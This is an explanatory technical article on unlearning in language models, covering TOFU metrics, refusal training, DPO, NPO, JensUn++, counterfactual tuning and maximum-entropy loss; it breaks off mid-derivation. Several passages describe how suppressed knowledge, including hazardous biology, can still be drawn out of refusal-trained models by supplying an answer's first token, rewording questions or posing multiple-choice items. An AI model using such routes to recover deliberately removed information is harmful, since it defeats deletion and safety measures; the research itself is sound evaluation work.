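# Targeted and untargeted unlearning in language models: how refusal training and maximum-entropy training conflict with retention

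## What unlearning tries to do and how success is scored

Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained model lose chosen information without retraining it from scratch. For a large language model, that information might be a person's private details, passages of a copyrighted book, or instructions for building a weapon. Models can memorise such material from the web text they are trained on. Data-protection laws such as the European Union's GDPR include a right to be forgotten, which lets people demand that a company erase data about them. Retraining the model without the unwanted data would be the cleanest solution, but it is far too expensive to do for every request. Developers instead train the finished model a little further, aiming to remove the unwanted content and nothing else.

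The hard part is leaving everything else unchanged, because a model spreads its knowledge across billions of shared weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and a change that erases one fact tends to disturb others. In *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) set two goals for an unlearned model. It should reveal nothing from the forget set, which is the questions and answers to be removed, and it should perform as before on everything else. They consider the first goal generally easier. The retain set is the data on which the model's behaviour should stay the same. The neighbour set is the part of the retain set that closely resembles the forget set, such as questions about other people of the same kind, and most of the damage shows up there.

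### Predictions and losses

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities that sum to one by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

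Training compares those probabilities with the token that came next. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, which is 0.41 if it was the first of the three and 2.41 if it was the third. The loss for a whole answer is the sum of the losses for its tokens. The gradient is the direction in weight space along which the loss rises fastest, and ordinary training takes small steps in the opposite direction.

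Two more quantities describe whole distributions. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. In the example it is 0.83; it would be zero if the model were certain of one token, and 1.10 (the logarithm of three) if all three were equally likely. Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far a distribution P lies from another distribution Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(j) · log( P(j) / Q(j) ), summed over all tokens j

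The divergence is zero only when P and Q are identical. When Q is the uniform distribution, it equals the logarithm of the vocabulary size minus the entropy of P, which here is 1.10 − 0.83 = 0.27. Pushing a model toward uniform predictions is therefore the same as raising its entropy. Swapping P and Q changes the result, which becomes 0.31 in this example.

### A forget loss and a retain loss

Most unlearning methods that change the model's weights fine-tune it on a sum of two terms:

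total loss = α × forget loss + retain loss

The forget loss falls as the model moves away from its old behaviour on the forget set. The retain loss rises as the model drifts on the retain set. α sets the strength of unlearning. *UnlearningSoup* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the weight (λ) on the retain term instead. This makes little difference, since the trade-off depends on the relative weight of the two terms.

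Two retain losses are standard. GD, for gradient descent, continues ordinary training, using cross-entropy on retain questions and their recorded answers. The KL retain loss keeps a frozen copy of the original model and penalises any divergence between the two models' next-token predictions on retain data, so it protects the full spread of probabilities rather than only the recorded answer. Papers differ in the direction of the divergence. Yuan and colleagues use the divergence of the current model from the original, which mainly penalises new probability where the original had almost none. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) uses the divergence of the original from the current model, which mainly penalises lost probability where the original had plenty.

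A low total loss does not mean unlearning has gone well. When Yang and colleagues tracked training runs on a small Llama model, the training loss moved steadily in one direction, while the balance of forgetting and retention on test questions improved and then got worse. This is one reason researchers rely so heavily on separate scores.

### Whether the new answer is specified

Yuan and colleagues divide forget losses into two kinds, according to whether training specifies what the model should output in place of the old answer. Targeted unlearning specifies a new answer, usually a refusal, which the model learns from forget-set questions paired with sentences like "I don't know" (the IDK loss). Untargeted unlearning only trains the model away from the old answer. Gradient ascent does this by raising the prediction error on that answer, and the maximum-entropy (ME) loss does it by flattening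 the next-token probabilities. The label "untargeted" is slightly imprecise for the ME loss, which sets a target for the probabilities but doesn't specify a replacement sentence.

An example from their experiments makes the difference concrete. One forget-set question asks for memorable book titles by Takashi Nakamura, a novelist who does not exist. There are three clear outcomes:

| Outcome | What the model outputs |
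|---|---|
| Old answer | Four titles, among them "The Breath Between Waves" and "Feathers in the Wind" |
| Refusal, after IDK training | "I'm not well-versed in that subject." |
| Meaningless tokens, after ME training | One Cyrillic letter, repeated hundreds of times |

On another forget-set question, ME training produced word fragments from several languages run together, which is closer to what the phrase "random tokens" brings to mind. Outputs can also fall in between. After training with negative preference optimization (NPO), a gentler method related to gradient ascent, the model gave two of Nakamura's real titles and made up two more.

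*Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) argues that it is better to specify the model's answer, because a method without a prescribed response can end in gibberish. Yuan and colleagues also regard refusals as friendlier to users. But a refusal is weak evidence of forgetting. Maini and colleagues had already asked how anyone could know whether the information can still be extracted from a model that abstains.

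### The TOFU benchmark

Maini and colleagues raised that question while introducing TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, which is now commonly used to test these methods. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the three most cited and used benchmarks for unlearning in language models. Researchers were still reporting new results on it in late 2026, for instance in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*.

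The benchmark's appeal is that researchers can control what the model has seen. GPT-4 wrote profiles of 200 invented authors, each consisting of 20 question-answer pairs, so no model's original training data can have included these people. Getting varied authors required a specific prompt. In an early trial with a looser one, GPT-4 gave most of them birth years in the 1970s and filled their book titles with "echoes" and "whispers". Fine-tuning on all 4,000 pairs teaches the model about the authors. For Llama-2-7B, it raised the overlap between the model's answers and the true ones (the ROUGE score described below) from 0.36 to 0.98.

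The task is then to remove 2, 10 or 20 of the authors, which is 1%, 5% or 10% of the data. These tasks are called forget01, forget05 and forget10. The remaining authors form the retain set, which is also the neighbour set in TOFU because they are the same kind of invented people. Two more sets test knowledge less closely related to the forgotten authors. *BLADE* (2026) counts 100 questions about real authors in one and 117 about world facts in the other. Maini and colleagues also limit computation by allowing methods to use only as many retain examples as there are forget examples, so one pass through forget01 uses at most 40 of the 3,960 pairs that the model should keep.

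Using fictional authors also makes a reference model possible. Anyone can fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model on the retain set alone and see how a model behaves when it was never trained on the forgotten authors.

The set-up is easier than real unlearning in at least one respect, because it provides an exact retain set. Maini and colleagues acknowledge that finding suitable retain data for a real deletion request would be a separate problem. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, conclude that benchmarks such as TOFU measure suppressed behaviour well but cannot establish that the knowledge is gone.

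### Six scores

Yuan and colleagues rate a model with six scores, each between zero and one. Three of them (ROUGE, probability and truth ratio) come from earlier work, and they added the other three to catch failures that the first three miss.

ROUGE, in the variant used here, is the share of the true answer's words that the output reproduces in the same order. A wrong answer can still score high. The recorded answer to one TOFU question is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction", which has ten words. An output that copied the sentence but ended in "Romance" would match eight of them and score 0.8, even though the only fact in it would be wrong. Dorna and colleagues tested how well ROUGE detects knowledge by training 30 models with the forget10 knowledge and 30 without it. When one model of each kind was picked at random, the model with the knowledge had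 the higher ROUGE score about 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Probability measures how likely the model is to generate the true answer, regardless of what it outputs. Yuan and colleagues define it as the average probability of the answer's tokens. Maini and colleagues use the geometric mean, which is stricter. For three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the plain average is 0.63 and the geometric mean is 0.43. For real authors and world facts, both groups treat the question as multiple choice and take the correct option's share of the total probability of all the options.

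The truth ratio (TR) is the average probability a model gives to five false variants of an answer, divided by the probability it gives to a paraphrase of the true answer. GPT-4 wrote both the variants and the paraphrase. The ratio uses a paraphrase because the exact wording from training may have an inflated probability. A model with no relevant knowledge should give similar probabilities to the false variants and the paraphrase, so its ratio should be near one. On the retain set the score is 1 − TR, with a minimum of zero. On the forget set it is 1 − min(TR, 1/TR), so ratios of 0.25 and 4 both score 0.75. This means a model that has learned to strongly favour the wrong answers also counts as still holding information.

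Token entropy tests an output for repetition. It is the entropy of the output's token frequencies divided by the logarithm of the output's length, so an output of eight different tokens scores 1, and one token repeated eight times scores 0. Yuan and colleagues introduced it after seeing outputs like one that correctly placed the Eiffel Tower in Paris, then repeated the word "work" over and over, and still got a perfect ROUGE score of 1.

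Cosine similarity compares a model's output after unlearning with its output before. A separate model, Sentence-BERT, turns each text into a vector that represents its meaning. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, with negative values set to zero. The score drops when the model answers a question and then adds invented material.

The entailment score is the share of questions for which one text implies a second, as judged by another model trained for this task. On TOFU, the order of the two texts depends on the question set. For retain questions, the true answer has to imply the output, so made-up additions count against the model. For forget questions, the output has to imply the true answer, which would mean that the old information still leaks. The judging model is unreliable on strings of meaningless characters, so Yuan and colleagues automatically record "no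 entailment" wherever ROUGE is below 0.1.

### Model utility and forget efficacy

Two aggregate scores summarise these metrics. Model utility (MU) is the harmonic mean of the six scores on data that the model should keep. On TOFU, it covers eighteen numbers, six each for the retain set, the real authors and the world facts. Forget efficacy (FE) is one minus the arithmetic mean of five scores on the forget set. FE omits token entropy because that score doesn't involve a true answer.

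The harmonic mean of *n* scores is *n* divided by the sum of their reciprocals. For five scores of 0.9 and one of 0.01, the ordinary average is about 0.75. The reciprocal of 0.01 is 100, while the other five reciprocals add up to less than 6, so the harmonic mean is 6/105.6, or about 0.06. The harmonic mean can never exceed *n* times the lowest score, so it goes to zero as the lowest score does, however good the other scores are. This severity is deliberate, because a model that refuses every question about the authors it should still know can have excellent token entropy, and an ordinary average would give it credit for that. However, a single score of zero is enough to make MU zero, so an MU of zero does not show how many scores have collapsed.

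FE has no such safeguard. If a model's output showed no trace of the old answer but the model still assigned that answer a probability of one, four of the five scores could be zero and FE would be 0.8. Before any unlearning, Llama-3-8B-Instruct already has an MU of 0.61 and an FE of 0.30 on the questions about real people that Yuan and colleagues use.

A high FE also doesn't mean that the model behaves as if it had never seen the data. The reference model, which learned only TOFU's retain set, still reaches a ROUGE of 0.41 on the forget set because plausible guesses share many words with the truth. A model can raise its FE by scoring lower than that. TOFU's original measure, forget quality, does compare the unlearned model with the reference model. It uses a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to check whether the two models' truth ratios on the forget set could come from the same distribution, and a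 p-value above 0.05 counts as successful forgetting. Yuan and colleagues object that the test uses only probabilities and can miss what a user would read. During one ME run on forget10, forget quality fell from 0.29 after the second pass through the data to about 10⁻¹⁴ after the third, although the sample output was gibberish both times. An NPO run on forget01 reached 0.92 while more than a quarter of its outputs still implied the true answer. These results make a good case for using FE to judge what a user can get out of the model, but not whether the model resembles one that never saw the data.

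Papers also use the same metric name for different measurements. Maini and colleagues compute model utility (MU) from nine numbers, *GRACE* (2026) computes it from three scores, and *BLADE* uses accuracy on the retain set. Comparing an MU of 0.7 in one paper with 0.6 in another may therefore not show which method preserved more.

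## Training a model to answer "I don't know"

Refusal training is ordinary fine-tuning on forget-set questions paired with refusals. Papers also call it IDK fine-tuning or rejection tuning, and *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) treats it as the representative method of targeted unlearning. It is also fast. In *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) made a model forget one public figure at a time, which took about two minutes per person with refusal training and about eight with gradient ascent.

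### The loss and its gradient

Yuan and colleagues use a list of 100 refusal sentences. A single training example works like this:

1. Take a question from the forget set, such as the one about Takashi Nakamura's book titles.
2. Draw one of the 100 refusals at random, for instance "I don't know."
3. Give the model the question followed by the refusal, and record the probability it assigns to each refusal token, given the question and the refusal tokens before it.
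4. Adjust the weights to raise those probabilities.

The IDK loss is the cross-entropy of the refusal, averaged over forget questions *x* and refusals *r*:

L_IDK = average of −log p(r | x), where log p(r | x) = Σ log p(r_t | x, r_1 … r_(t−1)), summed over the refusal's tokens

At each position, the gradient with respect to the logits is the list of predicted probabilities, with 1 subtracted on the refusal token:

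∂loss/∂z_j = p_j − 1 if *j* is the refusal token, and p_j for every other token

If the third token begins the refusal in the three-token vocabulary with probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the gradient is 0.67, 0.24 and −0.91. Training steps in the opposite direction, so it raises the third logit and lowers the other two, with the largest decrease for the most likely token. If that token began the old answer, the old answer becomes less likely even though it does not appear in the loss.

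When the training refusals are drawn from a large set, the average gradient on a token's logit at the first position is the token's probability minus the share of refusals that begin with it. Training therefore settles on a mixture of refusal openings, and the loss can't reach zero. The first token of the old answer usually begins none of the refusals, so training pushes its probability toward zero.

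Most of the change happens at the start of the reply. The absolute values of the gradient add up to 2(1 − q), where *q* is the probability of the target token. Before training, the model is unlikely to start with a refusal when it can answer the question, so the sum there is close to its maximum of 2. After "I don't", a chat model already gives "know" quite a high probability, so the gradient is much smaller.

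### Why the rest of the old answer survives

The loss also implies a limit on how deep this forgetting goes. What follows is reasoning from the formula, not an experimental result.

During refusal training, the model predicts each token from the question alone or from the question plus the beginning of a refusal. It never predicts from the question plus the beginning of the old answer, unless the refusal and the old answer start with the same words. The two therefore compete directly only at the first token of the reply. Training can still disturb later tokens of the old answer because every prediction uses the same weights, but no term in the loss directly rewards this.

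Suppose the old answer has ten tokens and the model gives each one a probability of 0.99. The probability of the whole answer is 0.99¹⁰, or 0.90. If refusal training cuts the first token's probability to 0.001 and leaves the others unchanged, the probability of the whole answer drops to 0.0009, and the model will almost always refuse. But if someone supplies the first token, the model still has a 91% chance of completing the answer.

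The measured probabilities fit this account fairly well. Yuan and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse questions about 20 real people, using GD as the retain loss. ROUGE on those questions fell from 0.81 to 0.002, so the output contained almost nothing of the old answers, but the average probability of the true answers' tokens fell only from 0.39 to 0.37. On TOFU, ROUGE dropped to about 0.01 on all three tasks, while the average probability stayed between 0.60 and 0.74.

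Those TOFU numbers also suggest that some of the damage reached tokens after the first, through the shared weights. The model learned the forget and retain answers in the same fine-tuning, and retain answers still score 0.97 after the mildest unlearning run, so the forget answers probably started near 0.97 too. Losing one token of a ten-token answer would lower the average by at most 0.1, and the actual drop was larger.

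These figures use a plain average, which can stay high even when the model is unlikely to begin the answer. In the ten-token example, it would still be 0.89 after training, compared with 0.50 for the geometric mean that Maini and colleagues use. A high plain average shows only that most of the answer is intact once the model has begun it.

Another way to get around the first token is to ask a multiple-choice question, which prints the old answer among the options. Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, tested refusal training with a retain loss that favours the original answers, using questions about hazardous biology. They found what they call masked knowledge: the model often refused open questions but still showed a substantial part of the knowledge when it had to choose an option.

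A model can also learn to refuse only particular wordings of a question. In preliminary experiments, Gu and colleagues found that refusal training tended to link particular trigger patterns to "I don't know", and the refusals often failed to carry over to reworded questions. *BalDRO* (2026) similarly warns that models may learn refusal templates as a shortcut, and *Confess What You Know* (2026) describes the method as suppressing knowledge at the level of behaviour. Plain refusal training is therefore a reasonable way to change a model's answers to direct questions, but a poor way to remove the underlying knowledge.

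### Rejecting the old answer too

An obvious fix is to train against the old answer at the same time. Direct preference optimization (DPO) was designed to teach models which of two replies people prefer. For unlearning, the refusal *r* becomes the preferred reply and the old answer *y* the rejected one. The loss compares the current model with a frozen copy of the original:

m = log[ p(r | x) / p_original(r | x) ] − log[ p(y | x) / p_original(y | x) ]

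L_DPO = −log σ(β·m), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

The margin *m* starts at zero and grows when the refusal becomes more likely than it was originally, or the old answer less likely. The strength of each update is proportional to σ(−β·m), so the constant β controls how quickly the updates weaken as the margin grows.

In theory, this covers contexts that the IDK loss leaves out. The term log p(y | x) sums the log-probabilities of every token in the old answer, each predicted from the question and the old tokens before it.

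NPO is DPO without the refusal term, but in the TOFU experiments that term made surprisingly little difference. The table compares the three methods by the average probability of the old answer's tokens after training. The figures are from Yuan and colleagues, with GD as the retain loss throughout.

| Forget loss | forget01 | forget05 | forget10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDK: raise the refusal | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
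| DPO: raise the refusal, lower the old answer | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| NPO: lower the old answer | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.13 |

Adding a refusal to NPO leaves the old answer several times more probable than NPO alone does. A likely explanation, which Yuan and colleagues didn't test, is that training can lower the loss almost entirely by raising the refusal's probability. With β at 0.1, raising the refusal's log-probability by 40 brings β·m to 4 and cuts the strength of the updates from 0.5 to 0.02, even if the old answer's probability hasn't changed. The old answer's probability also falls slowly at first, because the gradient on a token with probability 0.99 has a total size of only 0.02 before weighting, compared with nearly 2 for an unlikely refusal token.

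DPO also failed to produce refusals reliably when the forget set was small. On forget01, its ROUGE was still 0.36, compared with 0.01 for the IDK loss. Ye and colleagues got mixed results on real public figures. Llama-3-8B-Instruct still answered 45% of forget questions correctly after DPO with refusals, slightly better than the 52% after plain refusal training. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, plain refusal training did better, with 30% correct against 56% after DPO. DPO also took about 37 minutes per person instead of two, partly because it needs the reference model.

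### JensUn and a bounded loss

JensUn, which Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, introduced, keeps the idea of a fixed refusal and changes the way training measures the distance to it. In place of cross-entropy it uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This compares two distributions P and Q with their average M:

JSD(P‖Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q)

The divergence is the same whichever distribution comes first and never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, while cross-entropy grows without limit as the probability of the target token approaches zero.

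For every forget question, the target is "No idea", repeated and cut to the length of the old answer. The forget loss sums the divergences between the model's predictions and the target tokens. The retain loss uses the same divergence to keep predictions on retain data close to the original model's.

The main difference lies in the size of the gradient at the logits. If the target token has probability *q*, Singh and colleagues prove that the absolute values add up to:

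- 2(1 − q) for cross-entropy
- q(1 − q) · log((1 + q)/q) for the Jensen–Shannon divergence

When the refusal's probability *q* is 0.001, the gradient of cross-entropy has size 2.00 and that of the Jensen–Shannon divergence 0.007. At *q* = 0.3 the sizes are 1.40 and 0.31, and at 0.9 they are 0.20 and 0.07. Cross-entropy's gradient is therefore largest at the start of training, when the refusal is least likely. The retain loss has no gradient at that point because the model hasn't yet moved away from the original. In a run by Singh and colleagues with KL divergence, which is equivalent to cross-entropy for a fixed target, the quality of the model's general responses dropped early and never recovered, whereas it stayed stable with the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

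That balance doesn't last the whole run. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) report that the forget gradient still dominates early in training with this type of loss. The formula is consistent with both observations because the gradient is tiny only while the refusal is very unlikely, then grows and peaks when *q* is around 0.3.

JensUn deepens forgetting less than its loss alone might suggest. It predicts each target token from the question and the earlier target tokens, so the old answer's words never appear in the context, and the target again competes directly with the old answer only at the first token. The bounded loss lets training run longer without ruining the model, which gives indirect effects more time to build up. JensUn does well when Singh and colleagues reword the questions, but this doesn't test what happens when the prompt supplies part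 of the answer.

Cutting the target to the old answer's length may teach the model to start a refusal without finishing it. If the old answer is a single token, training only teaches the model to produce "No". Peleg and colleagues show a JensUn model answering a question about Britney Spears with "No doubt's lead singer, Gwen Stefani", which looks like a refusal that became a different answer after its first word.

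### Refusing partway through an answer

JensUn++, from July 2026, addresses the missing contexts by training the model to switch to a refusal after any number of tokens of the old answer. Peleg and colleagues call this stochastic prefix-mixing and note that it resembles a safety training technique in which a model learns to recover after starting a harmful reply.

For each forget example, training draws a number *i* and places the first *i* tokens of the old answer before the refusal. Half the time *i* is zero, and the refusal immediately follows the question. Otherwise, the probability of each length is proportional to 1/*i*, so shorter beginnings are more common. For a four-token answer, the probabilities of including one, two, three or four tokens are 0.24, 0.12, 0.08 and 0.06.

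Consider the question of how many seconds after liftoff the space shuttle Challenger broke apart. The old answer is "73 seconds", and Llama's refusal is "Unfortunately, I am unable to verify this information." Treating each word as one token, an example with *i* = 2 trains these predictions:

| Text after the question | Token the model should predict |
|---|---|
| (nothing) | Unfortunately, |
| 73 | Unfortunately, |
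| 73 seconds | Unfortunately, |
| 73 seconds Unfortunately, | I |
| 73 seconds Unfortunately, I | am |

The second row is the important one because it trains the model to produce "Unfortunately," instead of "seconds" where the old answer would have continued. Ordinary refusal training never includes that row.

The forget loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence at each of these positions. The first position carries half the total weight, because a wrong first token sends the rest of the reply down a different path, and the other positions share the remainder equally. The retain loss uses the same weights and compares the model with the original. The complete objective is:

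L = λ_f · α · L_forget + λ_r · L_retain, where α = ‖g_retain‖ / (‖g_forget‖ + 0.00001)

Here the *g* terms are the gradients at the logits and the λ terms are fixed weights. The factor α scales the forget gradient to roughly the size of the retain gradient, and applies only while both losses are above a small threshold.

Peleg and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time, using a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 25 facts about the Challenger disaster. A fact counted as forgotten only if the model did not reveal it under any version of its questions, including paraphrases and indirect questions. With the full method, the model revealed none of the facts. When every refusal came directly after the question, it revealed 12 of the 25 (48%), even though the training loss in that run had fallen below one millionth, meaning the model had learned its training examples almost perfectly.

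This is the best evidence that refusal training needs to go beyond the first token. The result is slightly surprising, because the test mostly reworded the questions and didn't supply the beginnings of answers. Training the model to switch to a refusal mid-answer seems to make the refusal carry over to new questions too. The comparison covers only one topic and one small model, and it would be good to repeat it on TOFU.

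Other parts of the method mattered less for forgetting. Removing the extra targets on the supplied tokens (the first two rows of the table) still left no facts known, but lowered accuracy on retain questions from 50.5% to 48.8%. Without the balancing factor, forgetting required a much higher learning rate.

The wording of the refusal also had an effect. To find a natural refusal, Peleg and colleagues asked each original model things it couldn't know, such as what Abraham Lincoln ate for breakfast on a particular morning in 1863. They then added "Unfortunately," before its reply. Without that word, the Llama model still revealed two of the 25 facts.

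### Made-up facts as the new answer

Counterfactual tuning trains the model to replace the true fact with a false one instead of a refusal. The model learns the false fact from either question-answer pairs or whole passages, and the loss is again ordinary cross-entropy.

Training on a false answer in principle targets the fact more directly. If the model has learned that Stephen King was born in Portland, a training sentence saying that he was born in Beijing can have the same wording as the true one up to the name of the city. The two cities then compete at the point where the model would recall the fact, and supplying the beginning of the sentence wouldn't bring Portland back. This argument is also based on the loss.

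The experiments of Ye and colleagues are less encouraging. They used RWKU, a benchmark built around 200 real public figures, and divided the accuracy lost on retain questions by the accuracy lost on forget questions. A lower value of this retain cost means less damage for the same amount of forgetting. These are their results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

| Training | New answer | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | Retain cost |
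|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.92 | 0.92 | – |
| Refusal training | Refusal | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| DPO | Refusal | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Counterfactual passages | Made-up facts | 0.62 | 0.53 | 1.30 |
| DPO | Made-up facts | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.92 |
| AltPO | Made-up facts | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.61 |

AltPO, a method similar to DPO, trains the model on alternative answers to questions. It caused the most forgetting of any method here, so made-up facts can displace true ones. But all three counterfactual methods did more damage per unit of forgetting than either refusal method.

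Ye and colleagues trace part of the problem to contradictions in the training data. Developers often generate false passages independently, so one may give King's birthplace as Beijing and another as Tokyo. Some conflicts are harder to spot, such as when separate changes to King's father and grandfather produce an impossible family. Ye and colleagues found that the gradients from two passages pointed in opposing directions for nearly half the pairs of false passages, compared with fewer than 10% of pairs of true passages.

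To test whether this mattered, they wrote one consistent false profile for each person, generated 500 passages from it, and replaced any passage that departed from the profile. The opposing gradients almost disappeared. They then mixed these passages with the original contradictory ones in different proportions. Accuracy on forget questions stayed at about 0.50 in every mixture, even when 90% of the passages were consistent. With only consistent passages, accuracy fell to 0.376, a clear improvement in forgetting.

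The benefit was limited to forgetting. Retain accuracy was 0.57 both when no passages were consistent and when all were, and it peaked at 0.63 in the 90% mixture. Each mixture was run with only one random seed, so the sudden improvement in forgetting between 90% and 100% needs to be replicated.

The explanation is also incomplete. A model that perfectly learned a half-and-half mix of Beijing and Tokyo would still have no probability left for Portland, so contradictions must interfere with how training reaches that mix. AltPO deliberately uses several alternative answers to make the model less certain, yet it caused more forgetting than any other method in the comparison. Contradictions may do less harm when training also lowers the probability of the old answer.

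Even when the counterfactual passages are consistent, a model trained to state falsehoods may start inventing things elsewhere. Ye and colleagues measured this with HaluEval, a benchmark for fabricated content. Llama's score for avoiding fabrication fell from 0.71 to between 0.38 and 0.45 after the three counterfactual methods. It rose to 0.85 after refusal training, although they suspect that the benchmark simply rewards excessive refusal. The contrast was weaker on Mistral, whose score fell from 0.82 to 0.71 after training on counterfactual passages and to 0.72 after DPO with refusals.

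## Pushing predictions toward a uniform distribution

Untargeted methods do not specify a replacement answer. The simplest, gradient ascent (GA), trains the model to increase its prediction error on the forget set. The model learned the forget answers by reducing this error, so increasing it should roughly undo the learning.

### Gradient ascent has no floor

The GA loss is the cross-entropy loss with its sign flipped:

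L_GA = average of log p(y | x) over the forget set

Training tries to make this as low as possible. The logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so there is no lowest value to reach. The gradient at the logits is also the ordinary one with its sign flipped:

∂L_GA/∂z_j = 1 − p_j if *j* is the old answer's token, and −p_j for every other token

Gradient ascent (GA) applies a push of only 0.03 to a well-memorised token with probability 0.97. Once the token's probability has fallen to 0.01, the push is 0.99, and it stays close to 1 however long training continues. GA therefore starts slowly and pushes hardest when the model has already forgotten almost all of what it was meant to forget.

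Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result catastrophic collapse. When they ran gradient ascent alone on TOFU, model utility quickly fell to zero, while forget quality (the similarity to a model trained only on the retain set) improved briefly and then fell too. On forget01, forget quality peaked at the sixth training step, even with a retain loss. Stopping at the peak would avoid much of the damage, but they found no pattern in when it occurs.

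GA also does not control where the lost probability goes, so it can replace one confident prediction with another. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters*, argue that much of it moves to the second most likely token, which may be a synonym of the old answer. Their calculation assumes that the remaining tokens keep their relative proportions. With probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, removing the first token would leave the second with 0.24/0.33, or 0.73. The second token probably gains slightly more than this, because each gradient step raises the other logits in proportion to their probabilities, which increases its lead over less likely tokens.

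### NPO weakens the push as the answer fades

NPO keeps GA's direction but reduces the size of the push as the old answer becomes less likely. Writing *r* for the answer's current probability divided by its probability under the original model, the loss is:

L_NPO = (2/β) × average of log(1 + r^β)

This can't go below zero. Its gradient is the GA gradient multiplied by a weight for each example:

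W = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

The weight is 1 at the start, when *r* is 1, and approaches zero as the model becomes less likely to give the answer. As the constant β approaches zero, the weight stays at 1 and NPO becomes GA. Zhang and colleagues prove, for a simple logistic regression model, that the distance from the original parameters grows linearly with the number of training steps under GA but only logarithmically under NPO.

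The same weight can make NPO stall. For a ten-token answer with β = 0.1, the value Yuan and colleagues use, W falls to about 0.19 once training has cut every token's probability from 0.97 to 0.10, so the push has lost four-fifths of its strength. Because *r* compares the probabilities of whole answers, the push weakens sooner for longer answers. A 40-token answer reaches the same weight when each token's probability has fallen only to about 0.55. SimNPO, a later variant, adjusts for answer length and drops the comparison with the original model.

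When Yuan and colleagues doubled the training from five passes through the data to ten, NPO's forget efficacy stopped improving. They attribute this to the shrinking gradient.

The weight also depends on which model counts as the original. In another experiment, Yuan and colleagues removed TOFU data in a series of 1% requests, using the model from each run as the original for the next. Model utility fell to nearly zero within a few requests, although NPO could remove 5% or 10% in one run with an acceptable loss of utility. A likely reason is that each new run resets W to 1, even if earlier runs have already damaged the model's answers. Using the first model as the original in every run stabilised utility, but a company that has to delete someone's data can't keep a copy of the model that still contains it.

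### A retrained model may invent answers

GA and NPO are both meant to approximate a model retrained without the forget set. Zhang and colleagues describe a good outcome as fluent text that follows the usual answer templates but contains the wrong details. They were surprised to find that increasing the weight of the retain loss from 0 to 2 improved forget quality as well as utility. They conjecture that the retain loss preserves the templates while NPO removes the facts that fill them.

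Yuan and colleagues object to this goal. Finding and removing every mention of a person from the training data of a real language model is close to impossible, so nobody can say how a properly retrained model would respond. TOFU has a stand-in, the reference model, but it can make up false answers. When asked about the occupations of an invented author's parents, it described the father as a renowned makeup artist and the mother as a research scientist, although the author's profile lists the father as a civil engineer and the mother as unemployed.

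GPT-4o judged whether the stand-in's outputs on the forget10 questions were hallucinations. An output counted as one only if it answered the question directly and contradicted the recorded answer, so admitting ignorance did not count. The stand-in hallucinated on 74% of the questions.

Inventing an occupation for a real person could be worse than the model giving no answer. Other people might believe it and pass it on, and the person might have to reveal the true facts to correct it. Someone who had asked for deletion also couldn't tell whether the false answer came from unlearning or was an ordinary error.

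The 74% figure probably depends heavily on TOFU. Fine-tuning on its retain set teaches the model to answer questions about obscure authors directly, nearly always with specific details. A commercial chat model that had never encountered a person might be more willing to say so. Still, the result is good evidence that imitating a retrained model is not a safe goal in itself.

### The maximum-entropy loss

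Yuan and colleagues propose imitating a model with random weights instead. Such a model contains nothing from the forget set and can only guess. They treat its guesses as uniform, meaning that each of the K tokens in the vocabulary has probability 1/K. The ME loss is the divergence from this uniform distribution U, averaged over the T positions in each forget example:

L_ME = average of (1/T) × Σ_t KL(P_t‖U)

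At a single position, the divergence simplifies because the probabilities sum to one:

KL(P‖U) = Σ_j p_j · log(p_j · K) = log K + Σ_j p_j · log p_j = log K − H

Here H is the entropy of the model's prediction, so the whole loss is log K minus the mean entropy. The loss is zero for a uniform prediction and log K for a completely certain one. Unlike GA, the ME loss therefore has a definite point at which forgetting is complete. For Llama-2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, log K is about 10.4 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms).

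This loss uses the old answer only as context. After each token of that answer, training pushes the model's next prediction toward a uniform distribution, regardless of which token actually follows. This makes synonyms less likely along with the original words. The loss also applies to predictions made partway through the old answer, which ordinary refusal training skips.

After ME training with GD as the retain loss, tokens in the forget answers had an average probability of 0.004 to 0.016 on the three TOFU tasks, compared with 0.60 to 0.74 after refusal training. A uniform prediction would give each token a probability of about 0.00003, so the model's predictions were still some way from uniform.

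### How strongly the ME loss pushes

Raising one logit changes every probability, at the rate p_i(1 − p_i) for the token itself and −p_i·p_j for any other token. Combining these rates with the derivative of p_i·log p_i, which is log p_i + 1, gives:

∂L_ME/∂z_j = p_j(log p_j + 1) − p_j · Σ_i p_i(log p_i + 1)

The sum on the right equals 1 − H, so the two ones cancel and leave:

∂L_ME/∂z_j = p_j(log p_j + H)

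The expression is positive when p_j is greater than e^(−H), and training lowers those logits. It raises the logits of tokens below that threshold.

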